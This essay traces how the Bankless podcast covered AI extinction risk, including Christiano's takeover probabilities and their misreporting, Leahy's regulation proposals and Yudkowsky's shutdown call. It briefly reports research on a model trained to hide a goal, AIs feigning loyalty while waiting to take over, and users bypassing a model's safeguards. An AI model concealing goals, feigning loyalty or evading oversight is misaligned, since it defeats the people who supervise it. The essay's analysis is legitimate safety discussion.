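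Looking inside networks might reveal what a model is trying to do without relying on its answers. In March 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its researchers deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and four other teams tried to discover what it was. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's inner workings and training data as well as talk to it, while the fourth could only talk to it. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find.

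The last remedy was a pause, which the hosts raised about a month after the open letter had asked for one. In November 2026 Christiano was calling for one kind of pause, in which laboratories would stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from thieves. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He reasoned that China might otherwise steal a rapidly improving AI, and that an American laboratory that saw its own models going wrong would then be unable to slow down.

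Others doubt that now is the right time to pause. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduced a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil with the objection that if the world pauses now, people still won't understand what is at stake. Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. They agreed that the situation required a plan either way, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty.

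### Two minutes of numbers

A little over nine minutes into the Bankless episode, the hosts asked Christiano how likely a full Yudkowsky-style doom was. He said there was maybe a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most people dead, and that the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reached human level might be more like 50-50.

Christiano explained the higher figure by the pace of change he expected. Yudkowsky expected an extremely fast transformation, while Christiano imagined about a year of accelerating change. Many things that happen in that year may feel like AI problems, he said, because they come so soon after people build AI. For example, if new weapons led to a terrible war, people might blame AI even though no AI had tried to take over.

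In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman gave Bankless subscribers only the lower figure, which he described as a 10–20% chance that misalignment leads to a catastrophe for the human race. He said that the hosts were sounding the alarm because even crypto was under threat, that AI was coming for "our blockchains", and that it might be the largest Moloch trap people would face in their lifetimes. "This is not a drill," he wrote. He also told readers that the physicist Max Tegmark wanted a six-month pause on all AI development, although the open letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

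Bankless sold this episode as a collectible too, with a picture based on Christiano's remark about the most likely way we die. This time 10% of the proceeds went to Bankless' own DAO instead of to MIRI.

### What the numbers meant

On 27 April, three days after the general release, Christiano published a list of his estimates on LessWrong. He explained in the comments that he had quoted some numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them. The list separates three outcomes that "doom" can mean:

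- **AI takeover: 22%.** AI systems govern the world without sharing our values or caring much about helping us. He gave 15% to a takeover by systems that people build, and 7% to a later takeover by smarter systems that AI builds.
- **Most people dead within ten years of powerful AI: 20%.** By powerful AI, he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. He attributed 11% to takeover and 9% to other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism.
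- **Humanity's future irreversibly damaged within those ten years: 46%.** This combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and another 15% for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dictatorship or driving ourselves crazy.

The percentages add up to 88%, but they overlap. They are easier to follow as 100 possible futures:

| Futures out of 100 | AI takeover | Most people dead | Future irreversibly damaged |
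|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | No | No | Yes |
| 54 | No | No | No |

Takeover happens in 22 futures (11 + 11), most people die in 20 (11 + 9), and the future is damaged in 46 (11 + 11 + 9 + 15). In 26 of those 46, most people are still alive after ten years. The two answers on the podcast correspond roughly to the first row and the whole last column. The table is slightly simplified, because takeovers could also happen, or kill people, after the ten years. Christiano said that almost all his probability of takeover fell within those ten years.

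Christiano thought people might survive a takeover mainly because AI systems might care about them a little. Yudkowsky thought it was as hard to make an AI care a little as to make it care completely, but Christiano found it plausible that a little concern could come from ordinary morality or from the messy values that training leaves behind. His view accounts for much of the difference between his probability of an AI takeover and his probability of human extinction.

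Young (2023) collected diagrams of Christiano's probabilities in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* because he found them easier to understand that way. A commenter objected that a future need not be either good or irreversibly damaged. For example, an immortal dictator might rule the world horribly for a thousand years and then mellow, since there is some evidence that people become slightly more agreeable with age.

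Christiano asked readers to treat his probabilities as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that.

### The headlines

The press reports that made the interview famous came out on 3 May, six days after this explanation. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in* (2023) used the higher number in its headline. The article quoted both answers and the remark about a year's transition, so a careful reader could tell the two estimates apart. Business Insider asked Christiano for comment outside working hours and did not immediately hear back. The article did not mention his breakdown, which was already public.

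*Fortune* used the lower estimate. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, gave both the range and the outcome in the headline, which made it the most accurate of the group. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* for Futurism, gave only the top of the range. She also wrote that the 50-50 chance applied once AI passed the threshold of human "sentience", whereas Christiano had spoken of human-level ability. TechRadar quoted both figures but added that the takeover would happen "eventually".

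The *Independent*'s report was the most misleading. Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, left out the 10–20% figure and wrote that Christiano saw a significant chance of AI destroying humanity. A reader would naturally take the 50% as the chance of that, but Christiano estimated that most people die in fewer than half of the futures he counts as damaged. "ChatGPT creator" was also an exaggeration, since he had left OpenAI the year before ChatGPT came out, although his earlier research had helped to make it possible.

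Christiano was partly to blame, because he used "doom" for the higher figure without defining it, right after the hosts had asked about Yudkowsky's version, in which everyone dies. But 50% also made a more alarming headline than 10–20%, and "irreversibly damaged future" would have been hard to fit into a headline.

### Comparing probabilities

Six weeks before the interview, Alexander had listed a range of estimates in his post on why he was not more of a doomer:

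| Person or group | Estimate in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 3% |
| Median machine learning researcher in a survey | 5–10% |
| Paul Christiano | 10–20% |
| Average person working in alignment | about 30% |
| Scott Alexander | about 33% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky, on a related question | 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 90% |

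The list shows how unusual Yudkowsky's certainty was. Alexander noted that other people also had estimates above 50%, but he had trouble thinking of any who were well known and had published a number.

It is less useful for comparing the people in the middle, because they may have meant different outcomes. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Christiano gave 10–20% as the share of humanity's potential he expected to be lost because of AI. On Bankless he gave the same range for the chance of a takeover with many or most people dead. These quantities can differ. If there is a 10% chance of losing everything and a separate 20% chance of losing half, the expected loss is 10% + 10% = 20%, but the chance of some disaster is 30%, and the chance that everyone dies could be anything from 0% to 30%.

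Alexander reached his own figure by asking whether an AI that can kill everyone despite human resistance will come before slightly weaker AIs that can help people prevent it. He expected the helpful AIs first, since they would have human cooperation and all the computing power they needed. But he thought the best argument for pessimism was that some of them might be like Soviet agents in the CIA, who seem loyal for years while they wait for an opportunity.

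Later estimates are no easier to compare. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gave about 35–40% to some form of AI takeover by 2040, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). The economist Noah Smith told Liron Shapira that, before he became more worried, he had put human extinction at 0.1% but the collapse of civilisation at perhaps 1%. Hanson remained below 1%. Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin gave about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050, so extinction makes up at least three quarters of that 12%. In Christiano's list, the death of most people accounts for only 43% of the probability of a damaged future (20 of 46 percentage points).

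The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple is a clear example of why it matters which outcome a probability refers to. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he said that his probability of doom had fallen from above 70% in 2022 to under 5%. He also called the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "100% inevitable". Someone who counts loss of human control as doom could therefore report his probability as 100% based on the same interview.

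### The same problem in 2026

Christiano has become more worried about the near future. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he put the chance of AI powerful enough to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures most of a star's energy, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He thought fully automating AI research could take from several months to several years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, and said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

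In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto and another interview to Patel, with new probabilities. If nobody slowed down, he saw a one in three chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year. He put the risk of an actual takeover in that year at about 10%. He put the chance that AI misalignment would prevent people from living normally within a year, because they were dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage, at "maybe 20 percent". He thought that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover about as likely as not.

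These figures are compatible too. The 20% includes the 10% for takeover and leaves another 10% for AI systems that do great damage without taking over. The coin flip depends on what people do and covers a longer period. But another Futurism article, Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026), began by applying the coin flip to "the next year or so". EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) gave the right period and the condition. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) also kept the condition.

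The coin-flip estimate was less of a change than it seemed. In the comments on his 2023 list, Christiano had already given about a 50% chance of takeover if people made no effort to avoid it, and he expected realistic efforts to reduce this to 22%. The conditions on the two estimates are not identical, but the similar figures suggest that he has changed his mind more about how soon the danger could arrive than about how hard alignment is.

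His most widely quoted line from Toronto is also easy to misread. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quoted him as telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most people in the room would die. The most likely cause of death can still have a probability well below 50%. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. If someone there had a 20% chance of dying in an AI accident, cancer would account for about a quarter of the remaining 80%, or another 20%. Above that level, an AI accident would be the most likely single cause of death, even if the person still had nearly an 80% chance of dying from something else.

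## Connor Leahy's interview and the podcast's later coverage of AI

Christiano had spent most of his interview on research. Two months later Hoffman, without Adams, interviewed Connor Leahy, who ran the AI alignment company Conjecture and thought governments could help sooner. Bankless released *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb with Connor Leahy* (2023) to early listeners on 23 June and to everyone three days later.

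Leahy had come to the subject through language models. In the summer of 2026 he recalled, in Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, that GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT, had shocked him in 2019. It made sense to him that a program could learn Go by playing a lot of Go, but GPT-2's makers fed it text of every kind, and it picked up patterns that nobody had pointed out to it. He co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open-source language models, then left that work for Conjecture, which Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him in the same week as Hoffman, described as closed-source. Yudkowsky wanted OpenAI to make the same change from open to closed work, on a larger scale.

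### Leahy's case

Hoffman and Leahy began with the intuitive arguments for worrying about AI. Leahy's usual argument doesn't require a theory of how training works. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2025), he asked who would win if a more intelligent species wanted our resources, and said he expected the more intelligent species to win. This is easy to understand, but it assumes that the AI will want our resources and won't care about us, assumptions Yudkowsky had spent much of his interview defending.

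Leahy supports that assumption with failures in existing products. He told Modern CTO that engineers wanted to stop chatbots from encouraging children to kill themselves but could not. This is good evidence that the makers lack full control, but weaker evidence that a system will form its own plans, because a chatbot can do terrible harm just by going along with the user.

The episode's summary mentions two categories of ways AI could end humanity, without naming them. In 2026 Leahy described two routes that differ mainly in speed. In one, companies build something that outcompetes people at war, business and persuasion. In the other, people give up one human activity after another to companies and their software, until machines can do all the work and nobody needs people. He thinks people have already done this with dating and friendship, and he said they were already losing to Facebook.

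He also told Hoffman that AI's progress rests on two exponential curves. Forecasters usually separate growth in computing power from improvement in algorithms, and the two multiply. Suppose computing power doubles every year, and every two years better algorithms double what each chip can achieve. After four years, computing power has grown 16-fold and each chip achieves four times as much, so the effective total is 64 times larger. If governments had frozen computing power at the start, the total would have grown only fourfold, which would take 16 months without a freeze. The freeze would therefore have delayed progress by 32 months without stopping it. The delay might be longer, since researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

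Leahy thought that ideology, more than money, drove the major players in the AI race. If he is right, laws that rely on financial penalties may not stop them. A company that wants profit will drop a product when fines and lawsuits cost more than it earns, but a founder who believes he is saving the world, or building humanity's successors, may carry on at a loss. Leahy has argued with people who see humans as a "bootloader" for machines, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed, and he calls the idea sociopathic.

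But even if ideology started the race, AI companies need investors and customers to pay for data centres, and those investors and customers want money. Leahy himself has recalled that when he worked at an AI company, clients asked only how many workers they could fire if they bought the product. Governments can put pressure on both investors and customers.

### Whether politics can buy time

Less than seven minutes of the interview covered doom scenarios, while about 40 covered regulation, its resemblance to crypto regulation, and human coordination. According to Bankless, Leahy considered government regulation the easiest and most effective way to gain time. In February, Yudkowsky had told the same audience that anyone counting on a political solution had not understood the technical problem, but by June he was calling for an international shutdown.

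In Yudkowsky's detergent story, a treaty faces three obstacles: the ingredients are cheap, cheats profit, and nobody can calculate the threshold of danger. Leahy answers the third well by comparing AI development to driving towards a cliff in thick fog. A driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop or crawl. Not knowing the threshold makes a treaty harder to write, but it is also a reason to want one early.

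In 2026 Leahy, who had led Conjecture until that year, was US executive director of ControlAI, a campaign group that was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence. The group borrowed its definition of superintelligence from an earlier bill by the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. As Leahy summarised it, the definition covers autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the United States government. He admits that this is broad but says it has to be, because nobody knows where the line is. A company could still sincerely believe that its next model falls below the line and find out otherwise after building it.

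Besides making it a crime to try to build superintelligence, as it is to try to build a nuclear bomb, ControlAI's plan would therefore regulate the steps that lead there, especially the use of AI to build better AI without human input. Inspectors could at least observe that use. But AI already writes much of the leading laboratories' code, so regulators would have to decide how much human input is enough.

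The threat of prison might outweigh the profits for American executives, but it would not deter a foreign dictator, so Leahy proposes an international agreement in which the United States and China check on each other. He has not explained in much detail how they would do this. He has dismissed hardware controls as a case of the streetlight effect, in which people look where it is easiest to look. Yet chips are what inspectors can most easily count, so his plan would be harder to enforce without hardware controls.

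Leahy also wants far more time than most advocates of a pause. He is open to superintelligence after perhaps three generations of work by the best mathematicians, scientists and philosophers, while Amodei has spoken of gaining a year or two. If a ban could last that long, it would answer Yudkowsky's complaint that a solution would come too late.

Joel Beasley, the host of Modern CTO, expected no ban until AI caused a disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks. Leahy replied that warning shots were already arriving every two months and nothing had happened. He argued that 99% of the work has to be done before the shock, just as civil rights campaigners worked for decades before the events taught in schools. Yudkowsky had seen the response to COVID as a sign that people don't learn from disasters. Leahy's explanation is more hopeful because it implies that a shock can lead to a law if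 campaigners have one ready.

His evidence comes from his own meetings in Washington. He says that more than 90% of the members of Congress, staff and others he talks to have never heard of superintelligence, or have heard only the word, and that over 80% leave a half-hour meeting alarmed. A former congressman told him that the handbook for new members set aside 25 minutes a week for reading and learning. These figures support his claim that many politicians are uninformed rather than opposed, but they don't show whether the alarm lasts, especially after a meeting with an industry lobbyist.

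Leahy also said that the White House had taken the AI model Fable offline because users could get around its safeguards. Technologists protested in an open letter that every model has this weakness, which Leahy said made the danger worse. The episode shows that a government can withdraw a leading model, which Yudkowsky's February remarks gave little reason to expect. But Leahy had heard that Fable would return on the day of the interview, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a government could maintain a ban.

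ControlAI has estimated that $50 million would give it a 10% chance of achieving a worldwide ban, and $500 million a 40% chance. These are a campaign's guesses about its own prospects, since nobody has banned a technology like this before. Still, Leahy's group had a use for $50 million, whereas Yudkowsky had been unsure what he would do with it.

### From an episode to a separate show

Bankless kept returning to AI. These are some of the main feed's later episodes on the subject:

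| Date | Guests | AI topic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | Matt Hougan and Ryan Rasmussen of Bitwise, a crypto investment firm | Joke currencies linked to AI agents |
| 4 June 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan | Whether AI is a normal technology |
| 15 July 2025 | Justin Drake, Ethereum researcher | Existential risk, alongside quantum computing |
| 30 March 2026 | Jeff Park | The "end of labor" as a trend for investors |
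| 10 April 2026 | None (weekly news) | Anthropic's Mythos model as a security threat |
| 13 May 2026 | Jasmine Sun, writer on AI and politics | The political backlash against AI |

Neither Yudkowsky nor his co-author Nate Soares seems to have returned to Bankless, even when their book came out. Soares discussed the book in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025).

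By March 2025 the main feed had a regular AI news series, the "AI Rollup", whose fifteenth instalment is listed on Audible. Two months later the company moved most of this material to a new show. In Bankless' *Introducing Limitless*, the producer Josh Kale wrote that the team was continuing to "triple down on AI" and wanted a separate feed for it. He mentioned the conversations with Yudkowsky as part of the history, but his thesis for the new show was that knowledge is the ultimate bottleneck on progress, and he promised listeners a close view of the future.

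Adams told listeners about the move when he introduced Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025). Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, believed AI was dangerous, and Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, criticized that view. Narayanan argued that new AI abilities take decades to change the world, because companies must first turn them into products, users must learn to use them, and laws and business models must adapt. He also doubted that superintelligence would matter as much as people think. He argued that computers can far surpass chess players because the players are limited by how much they can calculate. He thought most jobs were more like writing, where people are limited more by what they know and by how far any text can persuade a reader.

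Kokotajlo replied that a small advantage could be enough in AI research. He pictured AIs doing research and thinking roughly 30 times faster than people, but with no additional chips for their experiments. His team had asked researchers at AI companies how much a shortage of computing power would slow them down. Using their answers and other methods, the team estimated that research would go about 25 times faster once AI slightly surpassed the best human researchers.

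Narayanan predicted that the world of 2027 would look more or less like that of 2025. Kokotajlo said he expected the same, because in his scenario AI would advance inside the laboratories before it transformed the economy in 2028. The speed of research inside the laboratories is therefore a better test of who is right than whether 2027 looks ordinary. Narayanan said that if abilities accelerated massively and methods of control did not, "we're in a bad place", and that result would count against his view.

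Kokotajlo and Narayanan agreed that political action could come too late. Kokotajlo expected companies with superintelligence to capture the government, and said he would probably then give up and spend time with his family. Narayanan said he would retire even earlier, if the race to AGI came to dominate national policy. Both remarks support Leahy's case for preparing laws in advance.

Limitless, as the new show is called, had published more than 120 episodes by February 2026. Its description lists AI stocks, company earnings and venture capital among its subjects, as well as safety and alignment. None of the 21 recent titles it listed then was about extinction or an AI takeover. The closest was about a test of AI morality in social games. According to the show's listing, an early interview with Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, included a chapter on doom, which lasted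 less than seven minutes and came after discussion of investing, energy, Elon Musk and robots.

The coverage turned towards products and investment, though Adams's own part in it did not. Limitless' *Ryan Sean Adams* credits him with only four episodes: one with the investor Cathie Wood, the debate, an interview about the race with China to build superintelligence, and one with two writers who fear that AGI will make people obsolete. The dangers of AI also came up repeatedly on the main feed. Drake discussed existential risk there six weeks after Adams had said that episodes like the debate would run only on Limitless. In Bankless' *ROLLUP* (2026), the hosts discussed how Mythos could exploit unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, and what that meant for blockchains.

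### What the hosts came to think

In 2025, Adams told listeners that the question behind the debate had been in his head, and perhaps keeping him up at night, ever since the Yudkowsky episode. In 2023 he had felt unable to disagree with Yudkowsky. After hearing Kokotajlo and Narayanan, he said he could not understand how informed, earnest people reached such different conclusions, with estimates of the chance of doom ranging from 0.01% to near certainty.

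A year later, in Bankless' *AI Populism* (2026), he told Sun that "one of my biggest fears" was that opponents of AI would win so completely that the country would kill the technology and its benefits would go elsewhere. He cited Germany's rejection of nuclear power as an example. Hanson had made much the same argument to him in April 2023.

This need not mean that Adams now thinks Yudkowsky was wrong. Someone can fear both superintelligence and a ban on useful AI, and Leahy insists that banning superintelligence would leave useful AI alone. Adams also rejected a purely optimistic view, and asked Sun what bargain might spread the gains more widely. But the conversation no longer centred on extinction. Sun said that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a poll of American voters and was rising faster than any other, mostly because people connected it with jobs and the cost of living. Yudkowsky came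 up when Sun described the man who had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and had written about fears similar to Yudkowsky's.

Hoffman, who had told subscribers in April 2023 that this was not a drill, also talked mainly about work. He thought the poll understated how strongly people felt, and compared the "painful transition" that AI executives predict to an unexpected medical bill for a family with no savings. He advised keeping ahead by using AI well. He and Adams often discussed how to get more valuable output from Claude, and he asked Sun for tips. Then he read the disclaimer, which had seemed trite after the Yudkowsky interview three years earlier, and said that they had not really talked about crypto this time but that AI was risky too.

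## The episode's part in the 2023 surge of attention

In the weeks after Bankless released the Yudkowsky interview, a reporter asked the White House whether everyone on Earth was going to die. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Ninety-nine days after the interview's release, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority.

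The interview came before the surge of attention in spring 2023, but much the same surge might have happened without it. ChatGPT was already famous when the episode came out, and GPT-4 followed three weeks later.

### From February to May

| Date in 2023 | Days after the episode | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 0 | Bankless releases the interview |
| 14 March | 22 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
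| 29 March | 37 | The open letter for a six-month pause is in the news, and TIME publishes Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown |
| 30 March | 38 | A reporter quotes Yudkowsky at a White House briefing, and Lex Fridman releases a long interview with him |
| 6 April | 45 | Dwarkesh Patel releases another |
| 17–21 April | 56–60 | Yudkowsky speaks at the TED conference |
| 1 May | 70 | Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
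| 30 May | 99 | The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, publishes the extinction statement |

When Business Insider reported on the Future of Life Institute's letter, 1,125 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 eventually did. The one-sentence statement of 30 May ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a risk the world should work to reduce. It included no call for a pause or any other policy, which probably made it easier for the heads of AI companies to sign.

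Several of these events have obvious causes other than Bankless. The letter used GPT-4 as its threshold, so nobody could have written it in that form much before March. The institute behind it had held its Puerto Rico conference on AI risk eight years earlier, so its interest in the subject predated the podcast. Hinton said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, and that recent language models had changed his mind. Amodei had been working on the risks since 2016.

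The episode is more likely to have contributed to the events in which Yudkowsky took part, including the TIME article, which caused the most argument.

### "Shut it all down"

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that six months would not be nearly enough to make superhuman AI safe. Getting from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought safety could easily take half as long. He added that the authorities would close the field down the next day if it had to meet even the engineering standards for a bridge that carries a couple of thousand cars.

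Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop all large training runs worldwide, with no end date and no exception for their own militaries. They would close the big GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering that limit as algorithms improved.

Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AI that learns only about biology and never sees text from the internet. He explained to Patel that he did not expect people to solve alignment within a few years of a pause, but thought biologists might find ways to make people more intelligent, and that those people would have a better chance.

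The most disputed passage was about enforcement. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that would reduce the risk of large training runs.

Readers on the EA Forum argued over whether this was an ordinary treaty proposal. Its defenders said that countries already treat nuclear and biological weapons in roughly this way, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come before any bombing. Yudkowsky was proposing a policy for governments, not encouraging individuals to attack data centres. A critic replied that this went well beyond enforcing a treaty, because the strikes could hit countries that had never signed one.

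Another reader cited as precedents Israel's bombing of an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to a war. Someone else pointed out that Israel had nuclear weapons and the countries it bombed did not, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia. The precedents help somewhat if the rogue data centre is in a small country, but very little if it is in China.

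How reasonable the proposal looks depends mostly on the probability that AI kills everyone. Suppose a strictly enforced ban would halve that probability but add five percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. At Yudkowsky's estimate of 99%, the ban would remove about 50 points of extinction risk and be easy to defend. At Quintin Pope's 5%, it would remove 2.5 points. It might still be worth it, since nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but a small change in the assumptions would reverse the answer. One reader who put the risk below 20% called the plan "absolutely insane", but granted that it made sense for someone as certain as Yudkowsky.

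A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing the next day. According to The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), the reporter, whom Jean-Pierre called Peter (Peter Doocy of Fox News), first asked whether the government would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre mentioned a blueprint for an AI bill of rights from the previous October and said a comprehensive process was under way. Doocy then quoted an unnamed expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked if she agreed that this did not sound good.

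People in the room laughed, and so did she. He said, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She repeated that there was a process and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for turning to a more serious topic, the arrest of the journalist Evan Gershkovich in Russia. On the EA Forum, a reader compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, the film Hoffman had thought of during the interview.

The exchange shows that Yudkowsky's argument had reached a White House press briefing within a day. It is poor evidence that anyone in the government took the argument seriously, since Jean-Pierre announced nothing and mostly pointed to work that had begun before the article or the podcast.

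### Why he changed course

In February, Yudkowsky had dismissed a political solution. When Adams asked whether educating the world might help, Yudkowsky gave himself and MIRI some credit for the fact that people were not walking into the danger completely blind, but he didn't know how much further education could go. Even if one person in ten understood, he asked, what would they do? By the end of March, he was telling the readers of a general-interest magazine what governments had to do.

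Yudkowsky's view of what safety required had changed less than this suggests. When Hoffman hypothetically offered him absolute power over AI, he said at once that he would shut down the large GPU clusters. By March he thought it was worth asking for such a shutdown, though he had considered asking pointless in February.

He gave one reason in the article. Friends had told him that when people outside the AI industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they often said that maybe we should not build AGI. He called this a saner reaction than any he had heard in 20 years of talking to the industry, and wrote that it gave him "a tiny flash of hope". He gave Patel a similar explanation the day after the article appeared, saying that he had assumed, perhaps wrongly, that a ban had no popular support, and that it seemed foolish not even to say what ought to be done. He also said that nobody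 in government had contacted him in a way that gave him hope, and that he still expected everyone to die.

TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a short profile from about six months after the interview, dates his effort to persuade people not to build powerful AI from his appearance on Bankless. It reports that the hosts' openness surprised him. He told the magazine that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened, so he "doubled down on that".

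This is the best evidence that the episode had any wider effect. It fits Yudkowsky's description of the interview at the time as an experiment. It also fits the other explanation, since Adams and Hoffman were the kind of people his friends had described, intelligent outsiders who took the argument seriously.

This evidence is limited because the profile gives only one short quotation from months later, and "people listened" may refer to the whole spring. Yudkowsky's earlier explanations did not single out the podcast. GPT-4 had also come out in the meantime, and he told Patel that it was in some ways more capable than he had thought that kind of system could become.

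Patel objected to the timing. Nobody claimed that the systems of 2023 were dangerous, he argued, so a call to stop them might look like a false alarm and use up public support that campaigners would need later. Yudkowsky answered that by the time a more alarming model arrived, businesses might depend so heavily on the existing ones that stopping would be harder. A later limit on computing power would also leave less time before better algorithms made the systems dangerous. He had heard that people were already receptive, and he did not want to plan around a guess about when they would be most receptive.

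### Who started the run of appearances?

The Bankless interview is the earliest on MIRI's chronological list of appearances since what it calls a strategy pivot in early 2023. In April, LessWrong's *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast*, a page about the Patel interview, was already calling Yudkowsky's appearances "a real media blitz tour". By the end of July, he had given another dozen or so interviews and talks after Bankless, including one for Fox News, one for Bloomberg and one with Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas. Nate Soares also went on Bankless that July, two years before he and Yudkowsky published their book.

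MIRI has also told the story differently. In its April 2024 newsletter, Harlan Stewart credits the TIME article and the TED talk with starting the new wave of outreach, and lists Bankless further down among other unusually good appearances. He also mentions the "concerned questioning" at the White House, though the exchange included a lot of laughter.

The dates support the first version. Fridman released his interview the day after the TIME article came out, and Patel recorded his that same day. Interviews several hours long usually take more than a day to arrange, so Yudkowsky had very probably agreed to both before the article was published. The article may well have helped bring about the later appearances, but it very probably did not start the run.

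Bankless did not necessarily bring about these invitations. Once ChatGPT and GPT-4 were in the news, every interviewer interested in technology had reason to look for the best-known pessimist about AI. Yudkowsky was on sabbatical and had time. Altman had also given him some publicity in February by posting a selfie with him and the musician Grimes. Without Bankless, somebody else would probably have interviewed him within a few weeks, but the reception might have been colder, and he might then have been slower to accept the next invitation.

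### What the numbers can show

The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. These figures cover concern of every kind, including about jobs and privacy.

The podcast could have directly caused almost none of this rise. Fourteen percentage points of American adults is about 36 million people, and the interview still had fewer than 300,000 YouTube views in 2025. If every view had come from a different American whom the interview made worried, the episode would account for less than 1% of the increase. Podcast apps would add some listeners, but not 100 times as many. Any large effect must have come indirectly, through people who heard the episode and then reached much bigger audiences.

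Polls about extinction are harder to interpret because the answers depend so much on the question. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov named nine possible causes of human extinction and asked 1,000 American adults how worried they were about each. A little under half said they were concerned about AI. The results surprised the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which reported them in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023).

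People mention AI as a threat much less often when the question doesn't name it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, asked an open question about threats to humanity, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people included AI in their answers. Rethink Priorities, a research group that ran a similar question in the summer of 2024, argued that this format better captures the threats that come to mind spontaneously. A person may call extinction from AI a worry when a pollster brings it up, and otherwise never think about it. None of these questions covered where people had first heard of the danger, so the answers can't measure the podcast's influence.

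In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, LessWrong's staff reported that many new users had come to discuss AI and had less interest in the site's standards of reasoning. This change had begun years earlier but had become "much more extreme in the past few months". Traffic had doubled in a year. The staff began to consider limits for newcomers, such as one comment a day, and explaining why moderators had rejected a post. Yudkowsky had predicted on Bankless that the interview would send him a crowd of people with brilliant ideas, and LessWrong was seeing a similar influx.

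The surge had started before the interview. In 2021 no main topic accounted for more than 30% of LessWrong's posts, according to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*. Posts about AI rose sharply in April 2022, ten months before the episode. That month Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", Google announced the large language model PaLM, and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2. The doubled traffic of 2023 therefore continued an existing trend, to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 contributed.

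A commenter on *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, LessWrong's page for the Fridman interview, expected Fridman to bring more newcomers to the site than either Bankless or TIME because of the size and make-up of his audience.

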